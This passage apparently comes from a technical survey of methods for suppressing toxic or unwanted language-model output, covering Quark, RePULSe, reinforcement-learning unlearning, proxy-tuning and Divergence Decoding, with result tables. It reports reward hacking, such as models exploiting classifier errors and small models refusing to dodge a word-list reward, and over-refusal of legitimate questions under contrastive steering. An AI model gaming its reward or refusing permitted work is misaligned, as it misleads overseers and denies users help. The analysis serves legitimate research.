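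PPO came close to Quark on web prompts, so most of the gain over DExperts seems to come from training on graded samples, which PPO and Quark both do. Quark's way of using the grades adds a smaller improvement, mainly in fluency and on the story prompts.

The comparison with DExperts is also somewhat uneven. Quark and PPO trained on rewards from the Perspective API, which also scored the test, while DExperts trained on human annotations instead. A model that had learned to exploit the API's mistakes would do well on this test without being any less toxic.

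Human ratings confirm that Quark improves on GPT-2, but its lead over the other methods is much smaller. On web prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against DExperts, the figures were 14% and 10%. Quark tied with both PPO and the model fine-tuned on clean web text, at 12% each way, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the baselines. On story prompts, Quark led PPO by 15% to 8% and the fine-tuned model by 16% to 10%. As in the DExperts evaluation, raters compared single continuations, so modest differences are expected.

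Quark also did best at changing the tone. On prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively, Quark wrote positive text less than half the time (46.55%), but more often than PPO (43.13%) or DExperts (36.42%). When steering toward negative text, Quark lowered the share of positive continuations from 99.08% to 27.50%, while PPO lowered it to 32.22% and DExperts to 35.99%.

Here too, the reward and the test used the same classifier, which was trained on film reviews. One of PPO's continuations goes from a comparison of countries to Japanese car ownership and then, without a break, to "My first gripe with this film". The model seems to have drifted towards the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Still, raters found Quark's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in only 4%. They also preferred Quark's tone to that of DExperts in 32% of comparisons,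 and DExperts' tone in 18%.

### Repetition, where the two methods work better together

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with unlikelihood training, using the smallest GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. The reward measured variety by multiplying the share of word pairs that are not repeats by the same shares for runs of three and four words. If 20% of the pairs, 10% of the triples and 5% of the four-word runs are repeats, the reward is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The model generated half of its training samples with the top-token rule and half with nucleus sampling, so they included both repetitive and varied text. In the test it used only the top-token rule, which produces the most loops.

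| Training | Repeated word pairs | Perplexity on real text | Overall human score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.21% | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.89% | 26.22 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.12% | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.76% | 27.97 | 3.87 |
| Text by people | – | – | 4.07 |

Unlikelihood training did better than Quark when each was used alone, probably because it penalises the repeated tokens themselves, whereas Quark learns from a single number for the whole passage. Adding the unlikelihood loss to Quark's training step worked surprisingly well, bringing the overall score close to that of human text. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) had already combined unlikelihood with reinforcement learning, though in a different way.

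Continuations of a passage about an air force officer suggest why combining Quark with unlikelihood training helps. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model makes him a lieutenant colonel again every year from 1951 to 1963. After unlikelihood training alone, the text avoids repeated phrases but soon breaks down into stray symbols and half-words. Quark alone produces readable but monotonous text, with one promotion after another. With both methods, the officer gets a posting, a seat on a university board, a wife and two sons, but the dates are inconsistent, with his marriage ten years after his death. Quark's training on whole texts, chosen from the model's own better samples, may keep the language readable while unlikelihood training removes the repetition.

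The cost was considerable. Training Quark against repetition took about 600 hours of graphics-processor time, even with the smallest GPT-2.

### Which parts of Quark matter

Lu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of Quark and measured toxicity again on a separate set of validation prompts.

| Version | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
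| No KL penalty | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Training on the best group only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Best group only, without reward tokens | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |
| New samples under random reward tokens | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| New samples from the original model | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |

Training only on the best fifth of the texts gives the lowest toxicity, but Dist-2 falls from 0.79 to 0.43, which means the output has fewer than half the distinct word pairs that its length allows. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the few texts with the highest rewards. The worse groups are useful as training data because they contain plenty of ordinary language along with the insults, and the labels let the model learn from the ordinary language without writing insults after r5.

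The source of new samples matters just as much. If they all come from the original model, the collection never gets better than that model's best texts, and toxicity probability stays at 0.183. Sampling under the best label gives each round a better starting point than the last. Sampling under random labels gives results in between, since only some of the new samples reflect the model's improvement. Sampling more often also lowered toxicity for the same number of training updates.

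Dropping the reward tokens raises toxicity probability to 0.146. That version trained only on the best group, so it should be compared with the best-only version that kept its token, which scored 0.014. This tenfold gap is harder to interpret because the token was the same on every training text, which left no contrast between labels to learn from. Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps the new token makes it easier for the model to move away from its original behavior.

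The KL penalty had little effect at the strength used in the paper. Without it, toxicity was slightly lower and perplexity slightly higher. Raising beta, the penalty's weight, made the text more fluent but somewhat more toxic. The main reason Quark's text stays close to GPT-2's in quality is probably that the model trains on its own writing from all the groups.

### Faults in the reward

Quark makes high-reward text more probable whether or not the reward measures the right thing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the biases and limitations of the Perspective API, and they describe Quark as a way to encourage some kinds of text, with no guarantee of safety. For example, the API tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless mentions of minority groups, so Quark would sort such sentences among the worse texts, and the finished model might then avoid mentioning those groups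 at all. The toxicity scores would not reveal this problem, because the API would rate the change as an improvement.

DExperts can inherit similar biases from its annotators, but a developer can turn its alpha down or replace a helper model. After Quark, the bias is in the model's weights, so a developer who corrects the reward has to train the model again. A better classifier would improve Quark too, as Lu and colleagues note. Anyone can also use Quark to make a model more abusive by rewarding abusive text.

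### Training against rare bad outputs

In most reinforcement learning, even a good reward directly lowers the probability of a bad text only if the model writes that text during training. If an insult appears once in 10,000 texts, a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing it. As the model improves, it writes bad text less often, so training has fewer chances to correct what remains. Quark keeps its old samples, so it always has toxic text to train on, but it still can't label a new, rare fault until the model produces one.

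Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tackle this with a second model that looks for bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, reweights every possible text y by

P(y) · exp(−c · r(y)),

where r(y) is its reward and c sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose a model could give only two answers: a polite one with probability 0.999 and reward 2, and an insult with probability 0.001 and reward −6. With c = 1 the weights are about 0.135 and 0.403. The insult now makes up roughly three-quarters of the total. Because P(y) remains in the formula, the search favours bad texts that the main model might really write over arbitrary abuse.

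Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible text, so the second model learns to produce samples that approximate them. It keeps adapting as the main model changes. Each training step raises the main model's average reward in the usual way and directly lowers the probability of the bad texts that the second model has found.

The effect is clearest in a small experiment where Zhao and colleagues trained a reduced version of GPT-2 on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its output to two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact probability of a listed bad word. With PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, that probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. With RePULSe, it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

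They then trained two instruction-following models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe achieved better trade-offs between average reward and the rate of very bad answers, though for the smaller model only where that rate was already low. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading string of tokens to the prompt, but this test used only ten prompts.

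RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. It did well under a strong KL penalty, where the models had nearly finished learning. Under a weaker penalty, where training takes longer, the standard methods did much better than RePULSe with their extra updates. It is also unclear whether the search still works when the starting model rarely writes anything bad. Zhao and colleagues also used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad answers, so any kind of abuse it fails to detect would be missed in both.

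A similar method can estimate how often a model produces rare outputs without changing the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights the results to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including such an output.

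### Using reinforcement learning to delete facts

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, also applies reinforcement learning to knowledge unlearning, using a method called PURGE. To make a model forget the writer Stephen King, for instance, the researchers ask it questions about him and have GPT-4 pick out names and terms from the answers. After a manual check, they keep the 50 most descriptive. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise.

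PURGE trains with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. The model gives several answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four avoids the listed terms, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four mention a listed term, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

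Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and compared it with *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which trains on rejected text alone. Recall measures how much of the correct answer the model still gives.

| Measure | Original model | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the target, plain questions (lower is better) | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
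| Recall of the target, adversarial prompts (lower is better) | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |
| Recall of related facts (higher is better) | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.457 |
| Fluency (higher is better) | 133.58 | 140.90 | 133.15 |

PURGE makes the model forget much less than NPO does, but it does less damage to neighbouring knowledge and needs about 1/22 as much text about each target. Its lead in fluency is less meaningful than it sounds, because the benchmark measures fluency by how varied the word sequences are. PURGE achieves only modest deletion, since the model still gives most of what it originally recalled. Zaradoukas and colleagues also acknowledge that PURGE suppresses words and that the facts may survive inside the model.

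The all-or-nothing reward slows training because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards that also depend on how many listed terms an answer contains, or on how closely each term relates to the target. Four answers with one, two, three and five forbidden terms would all score zero under the original rule, but a graded reward can score them differently. With terms weighted by relevance, training took 500 steps to reach the level that the original reward reached after 1,500. The reward that only counted terms ended slightly behind the original.

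A finer word count is still a word count. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with a reward based on PURGE's word lists. Another language model then judged their answers to new questions. The median results over ten targets were:

| Model size (parameters) | Answers that refuse or avoid the topic | Answers that leak the facts in some form |
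|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 98% | 3% |
| 1.5 billion | 99% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 73% | 33% |
| 7 billion | 18% | 50% |

The small models learned to refuse, which is an easy way to avoid the listed words. The largest model mostly kept answering, and half of its answers revealed the facts, which the reward allows as long as the answer avoids the listed words. The standard benchmark hardly distinguishes these outcomes. At 3 billion parameters, all four rewards in the study lowered the benchmark's recall score, including one given simply for refusing.

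With a more demanding reward, leaks fell to between 1% and 3% at every model size. The reward used a language model as judge and favoured useful answers about the broader topic that did not reveal the target facts. This worked reliably only after Balbastre and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of such answers. Without that step, the larger models almost always gave the specific facts, so there was seldom a better answer to reward. In trials with the word-list reward, raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 did not solve the problem.

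Methods for deleting knowledge do not necessarily work on toxicity either. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) took an objective that scrambles a model's internal representation of dangerous knowledge and applied it to toxic text. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. They then trained simple classifiers to find how several layers of the model represent toxicity, and fine-tuned the model to remove that signal from each layer. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% across four models with seven to eight billion parameters.

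## Proxy-tuning and divergence decoding as substitutes for retraining

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders cannot do it when a company keeps the weights private. Several groups of researchers have therefore used the DExperts formula to imitate fine-tuning. They fine-tune a small model, measure how this changes its logits, and add the same change to the logits of a large model without changing its weights.

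### Borrowing the change from a small model

Proxy-tuning imitates fine-tuning by using a small fine-tuned model as the expert and the same model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert. The difference between their logits is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's logits.

The method is exact if the helpers are the same size as the base model. Let the anti-expert be the base model itself and the expert be the base model after fine-tuning. With alpha = 1, the formula gives

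z + (z⁺ − z) = z⁺,

which is simply the fine-tuned model. This is useless in practice, because the developer would already need the fine-tuned model. But Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, use the identity to explain the practical version, where a pair of small models supplies the term in brackets. The assumption is that fine-tuning would change the large model's logits in roughly the same way as it changed the small model's.

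Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A large base model knows the answer but may not stick to the question. A small fine-tuned model sticks to the question but does not know the answer. With made-up probabilities for three possible tokens:

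| Token | Large base | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Fine-tuned / base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.85 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.12 |

The small models' ratio is higher for places than for dates, and the large model gives Paris a higher probability than Beijing. Combining the two makes the right answer by far the most likely, although neither the large base model nor the small fine-tuned one would usually have given it.

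### The link to reward training

Mitchell and colleagues also derive the formula from training with a reward and a KL penalty. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, such training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − beta · KL(new model ‖ original model).

The best possible model for this objective has a known form:

P_new(y | x) = P₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x),

where P₀ is the original model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. With beta = 1, for example, raising an answer's reward by 0.69 doubles its weight.

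Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta · log( P_new(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ) + a constant that depends only on x.

One can therefore take any fine-tuned model and calculate a reward for which it would be the ideal result, even if its developer never used a reward. Mitchell and colleagues calculate this reward from the small pair and apply it to the large base model:

P(y | x) ∝ P_large base(y | x) · P_small tuned(y | x) / P_small base(y | x).

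They call this *emulated fine-tuning*. It is the DExperts formula with alpha = 1, applied to whole answers. The derivation also shows that raising the ratio to the power alpha has the same effect as dividing beta by alpha, so alpha = 2 corresponds to training with half the KL penalty.

This does not prove that the large model would have learned the same reward from the same training. One can express any change to a model as a reward in this way, including one that would not help a larger model, so whether the change carries over has to be tested experimentally.

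Generating one token at a time requires a further approximation. The formula assigns weights to complete answers, and Z(x) can't be calculated because it sums over all of them. The program instead rescales the token weights at each step so that they add up to one, which loses information about the answers each token could lead to.

Suppose a large base model starts an answer with A or B equally often, and the small models' ratio is 1 for both. After A, the large model always writes an insult, which has a ratio of 0.1. After B, it always writes something harmless, which has a ratio of 1. Weighting whole answers by these ratios gives A a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B a weight of 0.5, so A should come up about 9% of the time. If the program applies the ratios one token at a time, it still picks A half the time. After A, the insult is the only candidate, so rescaling brings its probability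 back to 1.

### What carries over from a small model

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, using GPT-4 to grade the answers. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a fully fine-tuned large model had over a small one. The reverse combination, a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning, improved helpfulness more. This fits the idea that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training and learns from fine-tuning how to answer people.

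The grades are noisy, though. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a factual error in only 61% of 100 cases. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of unwanted text, the researchers fine-tuned one seven-billion-parameter model to prefer helpful answers and another to prefer harmless ones, then mixed the two changes in different proportions. This produced a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and the share of harmful answers. Applying the same mixtures to a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off, again without further training, so a developer could choose the balance separately for each use.

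*Speculative decoding* can also speed up the method. For most tokens, the small fine-tuned model alone gives nearly the same probabilities as the full combination, so it can draft several tokens for the other two models to check at once. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The 70-billion-parameter chat model generated 9.3 tokens per second with ordinary sampling, although speculative decoding could speed that up too.

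### Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on standard benchmarks and called it *proxy-tuning*. They used Meta's Llama 2, which came in several sizes, each with a base version and a chat version fine-tuned for conversation. They took the difference between the chat and base versions with seven billion parameters (7B) and added it to the 70B base model. Meta had also released a 70B chat model, so they could compare the proxy-tuned model with one that had been fine-tuned directly.

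| Test (scores in %) | 70B base | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat | 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| School maths problems solved | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

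Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, averaged over the five tests. Based on the scores in the table, it closed 97% of the gap on instructions but only 53% on maths.

The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the small 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, measured in the same way. Adding the large base model helps, but the small model by itself provides much of the improvement over the base model with a fraction of the compute.

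The toxicity test prompts the model with a list of hateful statements about a group and checks whether it adds another. In one example, the 13B base model continues with an insult about disabled girls, while its proxy-tuned version objects to the statements and declines to go on. Proxy-tuning cut toxic answers from 67.4% to zero, but the small chat model also scored zero, so the test can't show whether the large model contributed anything. The test is also easier than the DExperts one, because Liu and colleagues took one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable token, instead of sampling 25 random continuations.

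More surprisingly, the proxy-tuned model gave true answers to 92.3% of the open questions, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model and 60.0% for the base model. It was only slightly less informative than the chat model, at 92.8% against 93.8%, so extra refusals can't explain most of the gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, and that proxy-tuning avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged.

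Their analysis of individual tokens supports the same conclusion. On the misleading questions, proxy-tuning mostly raised the probability of words that begin a certain kind of reply, such as "There is no scientific" or "I cannot provide". In maths problems, it changed the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, more than the right-hand side, where it states the result. As the researchers raised alpha from 0.2 to 2.0, the answers kept getting more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

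Proxy-tuning did much worse at programming. In one test, a 70B base model guided by a 7B code expert solved 70.7% of the problems. The expert alone solved 68.9%, and a 70B model trained on code solved 89.2%. In another test, the guided model scored 50.6%, lower than the 53.6% the expert scored alone.

Liu and colleagues explain this by rearranging the formula. With alpha = 1, it is the same as

z⁺ + (z − z⁻),

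or the small fine-tuned model plus the difference between the large and the small base model. The term in brackets is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which favours tokens that a strong model finds more likely than a weak one does. Before subtracting, the standard version drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.40, every token below 0.04 is out. A large base model's advantage over a small one is mostly general knowledge, which apparently adds little once a small model has specialised in code.

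Proxy-tuning drops no tokens beforehand, so it can make a very unlikely token the most likely one. After the small expert was fine-tuned on maths solutions that state the final answer after four hash signs, the large models it steered used this format in more than 99.7% of their answers. With the DExperts cut, this would have required the base model to give the hash signs a fairly high probability already. Without the cut, absurd tokens with huge ratios can also get through, although this may matter less than one would expect. When Mitchell and colleagues ignored the ratios of unlikely tokens in their own version, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt at one threshold and rose to 0.352 at a stricter one.

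### Lending a large model the habit of long reasoning

A polite tone or a refusal can depend on a few words near the start of an answer. Solving a hard problem is a more demanding test, because the model has to repeatedly try ideas, detect mistakes and backtrack across thousands of tokens.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, transferred the habit of checking one's work from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion. The small model had trained on long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while the large one, Qwen2.5-32B, had not. The method, ThinkLogit, takes the difference between the logits of the small reasoning model and those of its base version, and adds it to the large model's logits with alpha = 1. For example, where the large model would have continued with "Now" or "We",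 the addition can make "Wait" the most likely token, and the model starts to check its work.

Across six tests in maths, science and programming, the large model's average score rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%. The small reasoning model averaged 33.1% alone, so the combination outperformed both models. It closed 45% of the gap between the large model and a version of it fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to a version fine-tuned on 800,000.

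Longer answers alone did not explain the gain. When the researchers inserted "Wait" each time the large model was about to stop, it often just repeated its conclusion. They also trained the small model on pairs of solutions in which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. This raised the overall gain to 24.2%, but the pairs all came from maths problems, and the programming score fell slightly.

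The experiment is encouraging for efforts to suppress unwanted text because it suggests that the formula can change how a model writes over a long answer. One concern is that the difference between two small models contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including its side effects. Kini and colleagues found that models became much more toxic after extra training on reasoning. A small reasoning model might pass on that toxicity too, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure toxicity.

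### Divergence Decoding: imitating a model that never saw the data

The same formula can be used for knowledge unlearning if the two small models are trained on different data. In *Divergence Decoding*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Merchant and Levy train one small model on data that includes the material to be forgotten and another on data without it. The method uses the difference between the two small models' outputs to estimate how the large model would have behaved if it had been trained without that material.

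One of their uses is in finance. Someone who wants to know how a model would have invested in 2007 needs it to ignore the crash of 2008. An earlier workshop paper, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), already sets out two ways to use the small models:

- The *linear rule* is the DExperts formula. The expert is the small model that never saw the material, and the anti-expert is the one that did.
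- The *rank rule* subtracts the expert's logits from the anti-expert's, finds the k tokens with the largest differences, and bans them.

Suppose a model has to forget that a certain author was born in Lisbon. With made-up probabilities, the two rules give:

| Token | Large model | Small, with the material | Small, without it | Linear rule, alpha = 1 | Rank rule, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
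| Paris | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The linear rule still allows "Lisbon", much as a model that had never read about the author might guess the right city. The rank rule removes it. The linear rule would reproduce the retrained model perfectly if the change in the large model's logits were an exact multiple of the change in the small models' logits. Merchant and Levy added the rank rule because this isn't guaranteed. Its drawback is that it bans k tokens at every step, even when the two small models nearly agree.

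Merchant and Levy tested both rules on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented authors and then have to forget some of those facts. The large model had eight billion parameters and the helpers had one billion each. The overall score combines how well the model forgets, how closely it resembles a model that never saw the material (privacy), and how useful it remains.

| Model or method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
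|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the material | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Linear rule, alpha = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank rule, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The rank rule has the highest overall score, higher even than the retrained model it is supposed to imitate. But it forgets far more than the retrained model does, which should count against it if the aim is to behave as though the material had never existed. The linear rule imitates retraining better, with all three component scores close to those of the retrained model.

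Its success depends on choosing alpha well. At alpha = 1, the linear rule scored only 0.59 overall, worse than negative preference optimisation. Larger helpers, with three billion parameters, raised the score to 0.70. The comparison is fair because Merchant and Levy tuned the competing methods too. However, a developer with no retrained model to compare against would find it harder to choose alpha.

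Results were weaker on the news articles in the MUSE benchmark. Divergence Decoding was slightly better than the strongest competitors at making a model forget facts from the articles, but worse at stopping it from reciting the articles word for word. Merchant and Levy suggest that the helper models are most valuable when a question requires some understanding, whereas a simple filter can catch a copied passage.

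Tables of how often each three-token sequence occurs can also replace the helper models, and they add almost no computation during generation. These tables did surprisingly well on some of the MUSE tests, mainly where the questions resembled the training text, but failed almost completely on TOFU.

The paper proposes using the method against toxic text but does not test this. It suggests training the anti-expert on a large amount of toxic content and the expert on the same mixture of text as the large model. This may work less well than DExperts, which trained both helper models on online comments, because the formula would also penalise the informal style that toxic comments share with harmless ones. Forgetting too much would matter less here, because the model does not need to produce toxic text as often as a retrained model would.

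### Running costs and distillation

Two helpers are cheap when the base model is much larger than they are. If the large model has N parameters and each helper has n, the extra computation is about 2n/N:

| Base model | Each helper | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 774 million (GPT-2 Large) | 774 million | 200% |
| 8 billion | 1 billion | 25% |
| 70 billion | 7 billion | 20% |
| 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 9% |

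This explains why the original DExperts needed so much computation. Merchant and Levy measured more than 1,200 combinations of models and found overhead close to what the formula predicts. When the helpers ran on separate chips alongside the large model, they usually delayed the output by less than 0.1%. The delay also depends on the software. Zhang and colleagues ran their three models one after another, and the speed fell by about 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, although the formula predicts only 9% more computation.

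A developer can also use distillation to avoid running the two helper models during generation. The large model and its helpers together serve as the teacher, and a copy of the large model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on the material to be forgotten. Merchant and Levy did this with the linear rule. The distilled model scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, below its teacher's 0.78 but above every earlier method in the comparison, and it withstood repeated sampling about as well as a retrained model.

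Distillation takes computing power, so it reduces total computation only if the model is used enough. For an eight-billion-parameter model with one-billion-parameter helpers and ten passes over the material, the paper's formula puts the break-even point at about 130 times the number of tokens in the material. If the material contains a million tokens, distillation uses less computation overall once the model has processed about 130 million. Keeping the helpers makes more sense for a one-off analysis. It also lets the developer change alpha later, which a distilled model does not.

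### Helpers with a different vocabulary

Like DExperts, the methods that combine several models require a shared vocabulary. This is a serious restriction because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model may treat "unhelpful" as a single token, while another splits it into "un" and "helpful".

Merchant and Levy matched tokens by spelling. With helpers from three other model families, overall TOFU scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.59, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for helpers from the same family. They describe the results as still competitive, but negative preference optimisation scored 0.67 on the same test. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a similar approach, using a small Qwen model to improve the maths scores of large models from three other families, in one case by 25.9 percentage points. Perhaps approximate token matching transfers general habits,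 such as checking one's work, better than specific facts.

Hayase and colleagues avoid matching tokens by making every model predict the next byte, the unit of computer storage that holds one plain English letter. Their program finds all the valid token sequences that could produce the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. It then groups these sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. Since all models share the same 256 possible bytes, the formula works again.

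With this method, the researchers added the difference between two one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters and a different vocabulary. Llama's score on school maths problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the small fine-tuned model scored only 51.9%. On an instruction-following test, Llama's score rose from 0.88% to 33.5%, the same as the small model's. Generating text byte by byte is slower than generating it token by token, because a typical English token is four or five letters long.

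### One model under two prompts

Contrasting two models may be unnecessary if a single model can play both parts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the same model under two different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One prompt describes the wanted behaviour, and the other is a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." If z_s and z_d are the logits under these two prompts, the new probabilities are

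softmax( z_s + alpha · (z_s − z_d) ).

At alpha = 0, this is ordinary prompting. Higher values amplify the difference the special prompt makes. The method needs no training and no shared vocabulary between models, but it roughly doubles the computation.

The contrast works best where a prompt alone is too weak. When Dong and colleagues told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a student who is bad at maths, it still solved 91% of the problems with the prompt alone, compared with 11% at alpha = 2. But the same setting lowered its score from 92.5% to 75.5% when it was told to imitate a good student. On a test of precise instructions, such as length limits, alpha = 1 improved all five models by 1.1 to 8.5 points, while alpha = 2 left four of them worse than with no contrast.

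Another test measured whether a model with a narrow job, for instance as a medical assistant, refuses questions about other subjects. Dong and colleagues tried both the default prompt and an explicitly negative one, which described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the results were:

| Contrast with | Alpha | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
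|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default prompt | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default prompt | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Negative prompt | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Negative prompt | 2 | 97.1% | 55.3% | 3.5% |

With the default prompt, the model learned to refuse in general, and at alpha = 2 it refused more than half of the legitimate questions. Acceptance fell for all five models in this version of the test, although Dong and colleagues write that it stayed stable or rose. The negative prompt mostly avoided the problem because it described the fault precisely, but it had almost no effect on disguised questions designed to trick the model into answering.

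A developer could write a similar pair of prompts for insults or a verbal tic. In experiments by Kini and colleagues, an instruction against toxic content had only a modest effect. Contrasting the two prompts might strengthen that effect, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

### Cleaning the training text once

All of the methods so far, apart from distillation, add to the cost of every answer. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a way to pay only once, by using contrast to rewrite toxic training text before a model learns from it. The method has four steps:

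1. Fine-tune a small model on hate speech.
2. Ask a larger model to rewrite each toxic text without the toxicity but with the same meaning.
3. While it writes, compare its probabilities with the small model's, and lower the logits of the tokens that the small model favours most. The further apart the two models are, the more tokens the program changes and the harder it pushes them down.
4. Produce several versions at different levels of randomness, and keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

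The automatic adjustment in the third step replaces a fixed alpha. It leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged because standard contrastive decoding tended to produce incoherent rewrites.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 XL further on the rewritten texts and tested it with prompts about the groups the hate speech had targeted. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.42. For prompts about disability, which the researchers had left out of the rewritten texts, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. The model's general knowledge hardly declined, but its writing got worse. Perplexity rose from 17.53 to 21.45, and Dist-2 fell from 0.43 to 0.22, so the model used about half as many different word pairs.

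The same toxicity classifier both selected the rewrites and graded the final model, which could have inflated the result. A separate comparison suggests that this overlap was not the main cause of the result. Toxicity probability was 0.48 with the rewriting prompt alone and 0.26 with the contrast added. Selecting the best of three versions then raised it to 0.28, because selection also favoured rewrites closer to the original.

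GPT-2 XL had already learned from ordinary web text, so the experiment is closer to fine-tuning on clean examples. It does not show what would happen if a developer cleaned all the training text before building a model. The contrast may become less important as rewriting models improve. It helped when the rewriting model had three billion parameters, but with seven billion it had almost no effect and made the text slightly worse.

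## Decoding methods that look ahead and step in only when needed

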